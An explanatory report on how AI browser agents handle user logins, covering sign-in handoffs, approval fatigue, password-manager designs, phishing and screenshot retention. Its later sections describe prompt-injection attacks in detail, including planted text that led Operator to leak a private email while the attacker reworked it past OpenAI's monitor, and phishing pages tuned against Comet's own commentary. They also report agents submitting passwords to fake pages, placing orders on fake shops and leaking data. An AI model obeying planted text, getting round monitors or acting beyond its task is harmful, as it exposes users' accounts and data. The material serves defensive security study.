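In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people keep track of a computer-use agent while doing something else. In a preliminary survey of people who use generative AI tools, 12 described switching to other work during long tasks, and some kept checking back on progress. The researchers then had 30 participants solve arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. They made the agent enter two wrong scores in each of three columns, and varied how participants could follow its work.

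With only a chat window, an average of 2.51 errors remained. With a small, always-visible window showing text summaries, 2.32 remained, which was not a reliable improvement. The full Sidekick system had a window that changed from green through yellow and orange to red, and it replayed the agent's actions on request. With this version, 1.31 errors remained. Participants looked at the agent about as often in all three versions, so Sidekick seems to have helped them look at the right time. One participant said the text window's unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine".

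For a handoff, this suggests that people will often miss a line of grey text changing from "working" to "waiting for sign-in". The evidence is indirect, since the participants were sitting at the same screen as the agent and looking for spreadsheet errors. A person who is away from the monitor with her phone in her pocket is harder to reach, because she can't see a colour on the screen.

Once she responds, she may have forgotten what the agent was doing. Chang and colleagues kept the agent paused when a user returned, while Sidekick played a narrated summary with screenshots. This helps with a spreadsheet, but a replay of her electricity account would show her address to whoever sits next to her on the train. The replay should at least leave out the takeover. For a login, one sentence is probably enough, such as "I need you to sign in to your electricity supplier so that I can download September's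 bill".

### Approving out of habit

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Options, Not Clicks* that people who get many requests may click "Allow" by reflex or grant an agent more access than they intended. Incident reports are consistent with this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request.

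Better prompts help up to a point. In a small study, Li and colleagues let 16 participants limit a standing permission, for example to one folder. They granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as unlimited ones in a comparison system. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four designs per volunteer. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing where the file came from.

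| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the gain came from giving people more information. The extra benefit of arranging it around the consequence is uncertain, because the estimated range includes no effect and Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance. The volunteers were also probably more alert than usual, because half the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than in daily use.

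But fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action approved 40.3% of these excessive actions. Another group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

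Part of that gap may exist because ten of the 35 people in the second group had chosen "never" for private information, so only more permissive participants saw the prompts about bank transactions and private messages. But the rule-writers also did worse overall, blocking about 20 percentage points less of the overreach even when the automatic refusals counted in their favour. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the prompt appeared. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is too short to show much about fatigue over months.

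In the group that approved everything individually, 12 of 34 people let the agent read their recent bank transactions, though the task didn't require it. The request looked useful because the transactions would help with a trip budget. A customer might agree just as easily if her agent offered to open her bank account and check whether last month's bill had gone through.

People accept interruptions that save them work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 48 participants monitor agents and repair their mistakes. Checks during the task cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. But the researchers placed those checks where catching an error would save the most time, which may be after a password has already reached the screen.

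Products that learn from past approvals could reinforce bad habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than what the user wants. If a customer approved 20 requests without checking them because she was busy, software that treats those clicks as her preference will not ask about the twenty-first.

People who watch an agent work still need to read its requests. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent concentrated on the path it took and noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, often missing actions because the screen changed so fast. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 36 people working with a coding agent readily caught faults that made a test fail, but often missed silent ones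 while feeling confident. A password left on the page after a takeover is a silent fault, because the agent carries on and the bill still arrives as expected.

All these studies concern approvals and supervision, not logins. A takeover is harder to do without thinking than an approval, because the customer has to open the browser and type. The habit of not checking is more likely to show at the end, when she presses "Done" without looking at what is still on the screen, or at the start, when she types her password into any window that has a field for it. The program can guard against the first mistake by checking the page itself. To guard against the second, the request should name the site and the reason for the login, and she should see the site's address before she types anything.

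## Signing in without showing the model the password

A takeover gives the customer control of the whole browser just so she can type a password and a code, and the program then has to deal with whatever she leaves on the page. Some newer designs leave the agent in control of the browser and send the password to the login form by a separate route, either from the customer or from her password manager.

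### ChatGPT Work's sign-in form

In July 2026, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser couldn't sign in to anything, and OpenAI told users that a task would stop if a site required a login. Since 25 August, the agent has paused at supported login pages. A second model, which OpenAI calls a review model, checks the request and the destination of the user's details for signs of phishing or deception. ChatGPT then shows the user a form. Before typing, the user can check the site's address, look at a preview of the login page and open the live page. The username and password go directly to the cloud browser, and the user may also have to enter a code. The agent then continues in the signed-in session.

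OpenAI says the model can't see the username or password and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. In its release notes, OpenAI adds that it doesn't use them for training. As with a takeover of a cloud browser, outsiders can't easily check these claims, and the password still reaches a computer at OpenAI.

The review model has to run before the form appears, because a warning is of little use once the customer has typed her password. A page that has fooled the agent must then fool a second model, although both could have the same weakness. OpenAI gives no error rate for the review model and says that its safeguards don't eliminate every risk. A customer who knows her supplier's web address should still check that the page's address matches it.

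The form didn't work everywhere at launch. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer signed in to a simple site on an iPhone but couldn't get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac. Apple's affiliate dashboard required a CAPTCHA, so he had to take over the browser and solve several puzzles. On other sites, the takeover failed because the screen froze or the login panel didn't appear. This was one person's experience a day after the release, and OpenAI may have fixed some of these problems since.

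According to OpenAI's release notes, the browser supports password managers. The cloud browser can't access passwords saved on the customer's own device, so presumably her password manager can fill in the form on her phone or laptop, but she still has to be present.

### Filling from a password manager

In other designs, the user approves the login and software enters the password. *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Wang, 2025) described one that the password manager 1Password released in early access on 8 October 2025. It worked with Browserbase, which runs remote browsers for agents. The agent requests a login from 1Password, which finds the right one and asks the user for approval. If she agrees, the password is sent over an encrypted channel to a 1Password extension in the remote browser, which fills in the form. Wang wrote that users had often been giving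 their passwords to agents to avoid interruptions.

1Password launched a version for Anthropic's Claude on 16 July 2026, according to MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026). It runs on the user's Mac, and 1Password has published a detailed account of how it works.

Suppose the customer keeps her electricity login in 1Password. She first pairs the 1Password and Claude desktop apps, and 1Password checks the Claude app's digital signature to confirm that it comes from Anthropic. When Claude reaches the supplier's login page, it sends a request that names the site and may give a short reason. 1Password treats the request as unverified and uses its text only to search for matching logins and to display to her. The text appears as plain text, so a manipulated agent can't make its request look like one of 1Password's own windows. She can approve the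 suggested login, choose another or refuse.

If she approves, Claude stops reading the page. The 1Password extension fills in the fields, submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it didn't, the extension clears everything it filled in. The extension reports success or failure only after these steps, and Claude then looks at the page again. Claude also receives the title, username and saved websites of each login she has approved, but not the password or the one-time code.

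Hiding the password from the model depends partly on Anthropic's software. 1Password controls when to fill the form, but presumably Claude's extension has to stop reading at the right moment. 1Password lists trusting the paired app as a risk it accepts, though it notes that a compromised app would still need the user's approval each time a login is released.

An approval covers a session, which can include more than one login. According to ITPro's *1Password teams up with Anthropic to give Claude access to your credentials*, Claude can work across several sites in a task without prompting the user at each step. 1Password discards the approved logins when the task ends, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first. If the supplier's site logs Claude out before then, Claude can probably sign in again without asking the user.

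The customer may still have to help with the code. 1Password can fill in codes it generates itself, as an authenticator app does, but this supplier sends its codes to her phone. 1Password says the Claude version doesn't support passkeys and may not work on sites that use "Sign in with Google" or similar buttons.

Ordinary autofill offers much less protection. *LoginTrap* (2026), a paper on attacks against web agents, cites earlier findings that browsers can release form data into hidden fields. *Mind the Web* (2025) demonstrated an attack in which an agent called Do Browser exposed a Facebook login that the browser had filled in. 1Password requires some input from the user before it fills in a login, partly to guard against phishing, but an agent that controls the browser may be able to supply that input.

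Hall and Sen (2026) warned of this risk in January in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*. If planted text misled an agent while the extension was unlocked, the agent could trigger autofill on a matching site. It could also open 1Password's website, which might sign in automatically, and view the passwords stored there. 1Password added a setting to turn off the automatic sign-in.

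In July 1Password added Agentic Mode, which removes the extension's suggestions and notifications from any tab a compatible agent is controlling. The Next Web cautioned at the time, in *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*, that it was not yet clear whether the overall design would withstand prompt injection.

On 22 October 2026, 1Password announced a service for more agents, starting with Meta's Muse and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. TechRadar's *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you* listed ChatGPT Work as "coming soon". How often the user must approve a login will depend on the agent, according to Mynavi News' *1Password、AIにパスワードを渡さずログイン AIエージェント向け連携機能を発表* (2026), so the rules for Claude may not apply to the others.

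### When Chrome asks before signing in

Google has built a similar step into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the agent needs the user's confirmation before it lets Chrome sign in with a password from Google Password Manager. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords.

Chrome also checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals, and asks the user before the agent opens one. Parker is less definite about purchases, payments and messages, saying only that the agent "will try to pause" and either ask permission or have the user complete the step.

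The electricity supplier's site is probably not on that list, so the customer would see her first prompt at the login form. If she is still signed in from an earlier visit, she sees neither prompt.

Chrome has other checks that apply whether or not there is a login. A gating function determines which sites are relevant to the task, and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, can block any action that doesn't serve the user's request. The critic receives only a description of the proposed action, so text planted on a page can't reach it directly. These checks should make it hard for an agent fetching an electricity bill to open the customer's webmail. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome allows only known public addresses, because an agent could otherwise leak private data by putting it in the address.

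Google planned to keep separate lists of sites the agent may read and sites where it may also click and type. The first version kept only the second list, and Parker expected Google to adjust the rules as it learned how they affected people's tasks.

### Placeholders for passwords

A developer whose agent runs overnight can't count on anyone to approve a login. One option is to give the model only the name of a secret and have other software type in the actual value.

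In an example from an earlier version of Browser Use, a developer writes the task "Log into example.com with username x_user and password x_pass". The model receives only the two placeholders. When it asks to type `x_pass`, the software enters the real password in the form. In the current version, the model instead calls a function such as `type_secret('password')`. Browser Use can also store the seed from which an authenticator app calculates its codes, then type the current six-digit code without giving the model the seed.

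Magical, which makes automation software, leaves less to the model. In its *Browser agent credentials & authentication*, the developer setting up an agent writes a `fillCredentialsAndSubmit` command that names a credential stored in 1Password, the fields to fill and the button to click. A login spread over three pages needs three commands. This is more work for the developer, but the model doesn't have to figure out what the supplier means by "access phrase", because the command already includes that label. If the supplier renames the field, the developer may have to update the command.

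Because nobody approves each login, the software needs a firm rule about where it may type. Browser Use lets the developer list the permitted sites for each secret. Before typing, the software checks the address of the frame that will receive the text. A frame is part of a page that can come from a different site, such as a payment company's card form inside an online shop. Permission to type on the shop's site doesn't extend to the payment company's frame. If the software can't determine the frame's address, it doesn't type a site-restricted secret.

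These rules can still be too broad. In Browser Use's hosted service, permission for a site also covers its subdomains. By default, 1Password can also offer a login saved for `auth.example.com` on `support.example.com`. This is convenient when a company moves its login page, but some companies let other people publish pages on their subdomains. Browser Use advises developers to choose the narrowest address that works.

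### Signing in first or connecting an app

The customer can also sign in before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser on the user's computer that keeps its cookies separate from Chrome's. If she signs in only to her electricity supplier there, that is the only account the agent can use. ChatGPT can also use her normal Chrome profile through an extension, but she may already be signed in to her email, bank and shopping accounts in that profile.

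The user should sign in before giving ChatGPT the task. OpenAI says that the user and ChatGPT can see the same page in the built-in browser and that ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in, but it doesn't say there whether ChatGPT stops reading the page while it waits.

Developers can also avoid showing the model a password by using a file of saved login cookies, which Browser Use recommends over passwords where possible. The file needs as much care as a password, because someone who copies it may be able to get into the account without the password.

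A connected app can let an AI agent use an account without going through the login page. Typically, the customer signs in on the service's own site and approves certain permissions, and the service gives the AI company a token, a string that grants only those permissions. The customer can usually cancel this access later without changing their password. For example, MacRumors reported that on 5 November 2026 Anthropic added a feature to Claude that can read a user's bank and card accounts but can't move money. An agent using a browser signed in to the same bank might be able to read the accounts and move money.

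Some connections give much broader access. OpenAI's Data plugin for ChatGPT Work runs queries with the existing permissions of the account the user connects. If a finance director connects their account, the plugin could have access to most of the company's records.

OpenAI advises users to prefer a connected app when one can do the task, but a regional electricity supplier may not have one. If the supplier emails its bills, the customer could connect her Gmail account and have the agent find the bill there, but that would give the agent access to years of messages to get one document.

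OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet hides the user's real card number from both the agent and the shop. According to the 13 November entry in OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), it supplies a substitute payment credential once the user has approved the purchase with her face or fingerprint. It was available at first only to some Pro subscribers in the United States. An ordinary login form accepts only the real password, so a substitute wouldn't work there.

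### How the designs compare

| Design | Who or what receives the password | Whether a person is needed each time | What guards against the wrong site | What access remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work's sign-in form | The remote browser at OpenAI and the website | Yes, for each new login | The review model and the user's own check | A session in the cloud browser |
| 1Password for Claude | 1Password, the user's browser and the website | Yes, but one approval can cover a whole agent session | 1Password fills only on sites that match the saved login | A session in the user's browser |
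| Chrome with Google Password Manager | Chrome and the website | Yes, before Chrome uses a saved password | The user's confirmation and Chrome's limits on relevant sites | A session in Chrome |
| Browser Use placeholders | The agent's program, the browser, the website and sometimes the model | No | The developer's list of permitted sites | A session, plus any secrets still held by the program |
| Signing in beforehand | The browser and the website | Only when the session expires | The user, who opens the site herself | Every account open in that browser |
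| Connected app | Usually only the service, which gives the AI company a token | Usually only to set it up | The agent has no login form to fill | The permissions the user granted |

If a fake site's address differs from the supplier's by one letter, the customer may not notice, but 1Password won't match it to the saved login. She could still defeat this check, because 1Password advises users who don't get the right suggestion to update the website saved with the login, and someone in a hurry could add the fake address.

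Hiding the password doesn't limit what the agent can do once it is signed in. 1Password says that its protection ends at sign-in and that the agent product's own safeguards then apply.

### When the page displays the password

It is easiest to keep a password from the model when the page shows only dots and the first login attempt works. Suppose instead that a supplier's page shows the access phrase in plain text. The customer has an old phrase saved, so the site rejects it and loads a new page that says "We don't recognise the access phrase", followed by the phrase itself.

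Browser Use's placeholders let the model request typing without seeing the secret, but once the software types it, the next screenshot may show it. Browser Use warns about this and says that code written by the model can also read the field's value. The software filters the text that this code returns to the model, looking for the secret as typed and in several altered forms, such as reversed or encoded, but a version with a space after every letter would probably get through. Browser Use's earlier instructions recommended turning screenshots off, which keeps the secret out of images but leaves the agent to work from the page's code and text.

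1Password for Claude handles the plain-text field better, because Claude isn't reading the page while the phrase is there. The error message is harder to handle because the form went through, so the rule about clearing fields after a failed submission may not apply, and the phrase is now part of the page's text. ITPro reports that 1Password scans the page for exposed secrets after every autofill. That could catch the message, but only if the scan covers ordinary text and runs after the new page has loaded. 1Password's security guide doesn't cover these details, though it acknowledges that 1Password can't control what a website does with a password after submission.

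OpenAI says that credentials entered through its form aren't visible to the model, but it doesn't explain what happens if the website then displays them. Parker makes a narrower claim about Chrome, that the model has no direct access to stored passwords. A model without that access could still read a password from a page. None of these designs would protect an access phrase that the supplier printed on the account page, because the agent would read it along with the bill.

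To test these cases with a planted fake password, a developer needs a login page that shows the password as text, rejects the first attempt and repeats the password in its error message. Searching the screenshots for the password requires text recognition or a human reviewer.

An outside tester who can't search the model's input can still ask the agent afterward what the error message said. If the agent repeats the fake password, the model received it. If the agent doesn't, the test proves little, because the model may have received the password and declined to repeat it.

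## Fake login pages and misuse of signed-in sessions

An agent can correctly stop at a login page and still expose the customer's password, because the page may be fake. If she types her password into a copy of her electricity supplier's login form, whoever built the copy receives it, even if the model never does. Signing in on the real page also carries a risk, because the agent then has a working session, and someone who can mislead the agent may be able to use her account.

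### A login request on the wrong site

In August 2025, Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, tested Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, which can work through a user's inbox. For the resulting report, *Scamlexity*, researchers posed as an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo and sent an email from a newly created address, with a link to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. Comet marked the message as a task from the bank and opened the link without checking it. It then asked the user to sign in and helped fill in the form.

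Someone reading the email herself might have noticed the odd sender or link. With Comet, the user saw only the login page, and the request to sign in came from her own browser. Guardio argues that Comet in effect vouched for the page. The same thing could happen with the electricity bill. The agent searches the customer's inbox, finds a fake message headed "Your September bill is ready", follows the link and pauses at the login form. The notification comes from an agent she trusts and concerns a bill she asked for, so it is more convincing than the email would have been.

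Guardio doesn't report how often Comet treated the fake bank page as real. In repeated runs of a similar test with a fake Walmart shop, Comet sometimes refused or asked the user to finish the purchase herself, and sometimes entered her saved address and card details and placed the order. Guardio also has a product to sell, so its tests are better evidence that an agent can fail this way than of how often one does.

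Attackers can also refine a phishing page by testing it on an agent first. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* (2026), Guardio tested Comet again in March 2026, using software that kept revising a phishing page based on what the browser's running commentary had flagged as suspicious. Comet accepted the page in under four minutes. A page that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool the others, whereas an ordinary scam has to fool each victim separately.

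*1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes 30 workplace scenarios in which an agent has simulated email, a browser and a password vault. In one, a colleague's email links to a shared document, but the link leads to a fake Microsoft login page. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best overall safety score of the eight models in the results, took the real password from the vault and submitted it before warning the user that the address was a lookalike.

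Models seem much better at spotting phishing when asked to look for it. Meller cites a 2024 test in which GPT-4 identified phishing sites with 98.7% precision and 99.6% recall. In the shared-document scenario, where nobody mentioned phishing, the eight models averaged a safety score of 13%. All of them scored 100% after 1Password added about 1,200 words of general security advice, including a rule to examine an address before opening it.

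The agents in these scenarios entered the password themselves, so the benchmark doesn't measure handoffs. An agent that had to call the user would avoid submitting the password, but if it made the same mistake about the address, it would call her to the wrong page. The improvement with written advice also looks a little too good to accept without question, since 1Password wrote both the advice and the scenarios and sells a product for agent logins. Still, a developer could easily add such instructions today.

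### Checks before the customer types

ChatGPT Work's sign-in form lets the user check the page's address and a preview of the page. The address is much more useful, since a good fake looks the same as the original, but reading it takes some knowledge. For example, `northpower.com-bills.example` belongs to whoever registered `com-bills.example`, and the familiar name at the start doesn't show who that is. A customer on her phone may read only "northpower".

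The address shown to the person taking over also has to come from the browser itself. *Fake AI Marketing Sites Put a Browser Inside Your Browser* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes phishing sites that imitate ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Muse to steal advertising accounts. The sites draw a fake browser window inside the page, and the address bar in such a window can show any address the attacker chooses. Someone who takes over through a live picture of a remote browser could easily mistake the fake window for the real one. A handoff should therefore display the address outside the picture, where the page can't draw over it.

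A one-time code doesn't solve the problem, because the sites Abdullahi describes collect codes as well as passwords while the victim is still at the page. An attacker who receives a code within seconds can use it on the real site before it expires. A passkey would be safer, since the customer's device signs only for the site where she created the passkey, but passkeys often don't work in a remote browser.

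Browsers have built-in warnings about known phishing pages, but they miss many. Perlov and Warburg (2025), in *LayerX Finds that Perplexity's Comet Browser is Up To 85% More Vulnerable*, tested five browsers against 100 recently reported phishing pages. Microsoft Edge blocked 54, Chrome 47 and Dia, an AI browser, 46. Comet and Genspark, also AI browsers, blocked 7 each. LayerX sells a browser add-on that it says catches 98%, so it had a reason to make the others look bad, and the products may have improved since. Google's list gave no warning about Guardio's fake shop and bank page either.

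Before ChatGPT Work shows its sign-in form, a model reviews the page, and it can judge pages that nobody has reported yet. But Guardio's software learned to exploit the model that reads pages in Comet, and this review model may have the same weakness. An attacker with a ChatGPT subscription could presumably keep adjusting a page until the form appeared. OpenAI could make this harder by limiting repeated attempts and not explaining why it rejects a page.

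A password manager such as 1Password is the best of these checks, because it compares addresses and ignores what the page looks like. Its weak point is its own login, which the user may have to type by hand. Datadog Security Labs has followed a phishing kit called 1Phish that imitates 1Password's sign-in page. The first version, from September 2025, collected only an email address, but later versions can also capture passwords, secret keys and recovery codes. Someone who obtained all of these could get every login in the vault, so an agent should never ask a user to sign in to her password manager as part of a task.

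The customer can avoid most of this by giving the agent the supplier's web address at the start and telling it not to follow links in emails. The agent can still use the inbox to learn that a bill has arrived.

### What a cookie keeps open

When the customer signs in on the real site, the supplier's server creates a long random string and sends it to the browser as a cookie. The browser returns the cookie with every later request, and the server looks it up and treats the request as hers. The server checked her password and code before it issued the cookie, so the cookie alone is enough to get into the account, as Notebookcheck explains.

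An attacker can misuse a signed-in session by stealing a copy of its cookie or by misleading an agent whose browser already has the cookie. To mislead the agent, the attacker only has to get text onto a page the agent will read, and does not need access to the computer running the browser.

If a session stays signed in after a handoff, the agent also has access to the account during unrelated tasks. OpenAI keeps a session in Work's cloud browser for future tasks until the session expires. Suppose the electricity supplier's session lasts 30 days and the customer gives the agent one task a day. She signs in once to download her bill, and the agent can then get into her account during the other 29 tasks, including one where it reads strangers' reviews of vacuum cleaners. After a few months, she may be signed in to a dozen accounts in a browser she never looks at. Willison (2025) was nervous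 about Operator because it kept cookies between sessions by default and users could easily forget to erase them.

### Rehberger's demonstration

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who obtained Operator's system prompt, demonstrated the problem in February 2025. According to his account in *ChatGPT Operator* (Embrace The Red), he planted instructions in a public bug report on GitHub and asked Operator to look into the report, as a developer might. Operator went to the forum Hacker News, where Rehberger had signed in with a test account, and opened the account's settings. It copied the private email address and typed it into a page he controlled.

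No login page appeared because the person had already signed in properly for some other purpose, so a safeguard that looks for password fields would have had nothing to detect. Rehberger got similar results with Booking.com, where Operator disclosed a home address and phone number.

OpenAI's monitor for prompt injections stopped some attempts at the attack, and he refined the text between tries. About three weeks before publishing, he sent OpenAI the details, and the scenario appeared to have stopped working by the time his post came out. He expected that there were still other ways around the monitor.

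Later research found related weaknesses in browsers that run on the user's own device. Browsers follow the same-origin policy, a rule that prevents one website from reading another's data. An agent that reads both sites can carry information between them without breaking this rule. The University of Washington reports that four of the seven AI browsers its researchers examined create ways around the policy. In ChatGPT Atlas, the researchers got one website to steal information from another site embedded in it. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, their summary of the work, says that the conditions for such an attack also exist in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, if a prompt injection succeeds first.

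In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that the security company Zenity had used emails and social media posts to misuse signed-in accounts through Atlas and Claude in Chrome, and that neither developer had fixed the problems.

### How often agents resist

OpenAI measured resistance to this kind of attack when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It tested data theft through the visual browser both when the data was already in the model's input and when the agent had to fetch it, as Operator did in Rehberger's demonstration. The table gives the share of attacks that each model resisted, according to OpenAI.

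| Attack | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal data already in the model's input | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Steal data the agent has to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Distract the agent with irrelevant instructions | 82% | 89% | 95% |

ChatGPT agent was the best of the three at ignoring irrelevant instructions but did worse than the o3 version of Operator on both kinds of data theft. All three resisted data theft less often when it involved more steps, even though extra steps might give the model more chances to notice it. The two theft tests used different attacks, so their results are only roughly comparable.

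These figures are for the model without protections such as monitors, confirmations and watch mode, and the attacks were chosen to be difficult. A 67% score means that OpenAI was relying heavily on those protections, not that a third of users would have lost data.

Agents have improved a great deal since then. The 2026 results below cover prompt injections in general, not only data theft. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's own safety reports, as covered by VentureBeat (for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The last row is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

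| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a screen, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a screen, up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Browser, before safeguards | About 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Coding, tools and computer use, up to 15 attempts, with safeguards | 8.5% |

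No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 scenarios, which is impressive but doesn't prove that attacks never work. If the scenarios were independent, the true success rate could still be about 2%. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan that wasn't limited to browsers, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts. Gray Swan also ran the Astra test in the last row, but the attacks and safeguards may have differed, so we can't tell which model is more resistant by comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with Astra's 8.5%.

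An attacker who can try more times is more likely to succeed. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of the company's own automated attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at that rate would be about 3%. Gray Swan's 8.5% is higher, so its attacks were probably harder to resist as well as more numerous. An attacker who plants text where thousands of agents will read it gets far more than 15 attempts, although each customer faces only a few of them.

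Safeguards around the model can prevent many attacks. In earlier browser tests by Anthropic, an attacker that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards.

An agent can also leak data without an attacker. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Data ended up where it shouldn't in 4.3% of cases, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Meller's benchmark, all eight models forwarded a colleague's meeting notes without mentioning the database passwords in them, though most caught the passwords once they had the security advice.

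### Limiting what a session can do

**Watch mode**, which pauses the agent when the user leaves, was OpenAI's main safeguard for email and bank accounts in 2025. In ChatGPT agent, it stayed on for the rest of the task once the agent entered such an account. A user who was watching closely could have stopped Rehberger's attack, because they would have seen the agent open account settings when it was supposed to be investigating a bug report. But few people watch that closely for long, and Work's cloud browser is useful largely because it keeps running after the user closes their laptop.

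Asking the user to confirm stops harmful actions better than it stops leaks. Rehberger's attempts to change account details mostly failed because Operator asked first, though on one early try it changed his GitHub status without asking. It rarely asked before reading one page and typing into another. Similarly, when Astra was given OpenAI's policy on when to ask the user, its unauthorized transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its data leaks barely changed, from 4.3% to 4.5%. The same policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's leaks from 14.1% to 8.8%. Perhaps Astra already avoided the leaks that asking would have prevented, and the rest happened at steps it didn't recognise as sharing anything.

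Requiring permission to open a site may do more to prevent leaks. By default, ChatGPT Work asks before its cloud browser opens a new website, so an agent following instructions like Rehberger's should need approval to open the attacker's page before it can type anything there. Users can turn this requirement off, which OpenAI advises against, or let ChatGPT decide which addresses seem unsafe. They can also block individual sites, such as their webmail, and a block should hold even if planted text leads the agent to try to open the site.

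A separate browser profile, signed in only to the user's electricity supplier, keeps text planted by an attacker from sending the agent into the user's bank account. Willison went further and recommended a fresh session for each task. Neither measure helps much when a task requires two accounts, such as finding a bill in an inbox and then opening the supplier's site, because the agent needs access to both at once.

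For those tasks, the customer can give the agent a more limited account. Rehberger advised against letting Operator into a primary email account and suggested creating accounts for a single purpose. The customer could have the supplier send her bills to a second email address that she uses for nothing else. If the agent leaked that inbox, it would expose only electricity bills, and nobody could use the inbox to reset her bank password. Business software often has read-only accounts, which would suit an office worker who wants an agent to collect invoices. A household electricity account probably has only one kind of login, which may let the agent change the payment details as well as download a bill.

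Once the task is finished, the customer can clear the data for one site or all sites in the cloud browser's settings. This deletes the cookie there and signs the agent out, but the supplier's server may still accept a stolen copy of the cookie until the session expires. If she suspects theft, she should also look for an option on the supplier's site to sign out of all devices, and change her password.

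Clearing everything after every task means the next task starts with another login request, and she may get so used to these that she stops checking the address. If she stays signed in, an unexpected request is a useful warning that the page may be fake. Keeping the session is probably better for an account that the agent visits every day and that holds little of value. The electricity account needs one visit a month, so she loses little by clearing that session each time.

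## Where images of confidential screens go

Clearing the electricity supplier's session signs the agent out, but it doesn't delete the screenshots the agent took while it was signed in. One shows the account overview, with the customer's name and address, a chart of when the household uses power, and the last digits of her bank account. How long that screenshot is kept and who can see it depend on the product, the type of account and settings in several menus.

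### From the browser to the model

With ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, the screenshot is on a computer at OpenAI from the start. The customer's best chance to prevent this is to refuse permission when the agent asks to open the supplier's site. OpenAI lists comparing plans in a utility account as an example task for the browser, so a screenshot like this one is a normal part of the service.

An agent running on the user's computer takes the screenshot there, and at first nobody else can see it. In July 2026, OpenAI explained that cloud conversations in Work sync across devices, while local conversations stay on the user's computer. That seems to refer to the saved history, because the screenshot still goes to the model at OpenAI.

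Once the model has received a screenshot, the customer can only try to have it deleted. If a company other than the model provider developed the agent, that company may keep a copy too. Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in *PriMobiBench* that a model provider may keep screenshots for up to 30 days by default in the logs it uses to detect abuse, and longer in some stored conversations. A customer who has no account with that provider would have to request deletion through the agent's developer.

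### What stays in the conversation

OpenAI kept ChatGPT agent's chats, browsing history and screenshots until the user deleted the chat, then removed them from its systems within 90 days. A customer who never deleted the chat could still have a screenshot of her account in her history a year later.

OpenAI's help page gives no such period for Work's cloud browser. It says only that OpenAI handles information from websites according to the user's data-control settings. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says those settings let users export data, manage shared links and choose whether their conversations help train models. The customer can't tell from the training choice how long her screenshot will be kept.

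The closest current rule is in *How is data retained in the macOS app*, where OpenAI promises to remove deleted chats and files within 30 days. OpenAI makes exceptions for content it has separated from the user's identity and for legal or security obligations. A cloud-browser screenshot may count as part of a chat under this rule, but until OpenAI confirms that, the customer should probably assume the older 90-day period applies.

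| Record | How long OpenAI keeps it | How the user removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots from ChatGPT agent | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 90 days | Delete the chat |
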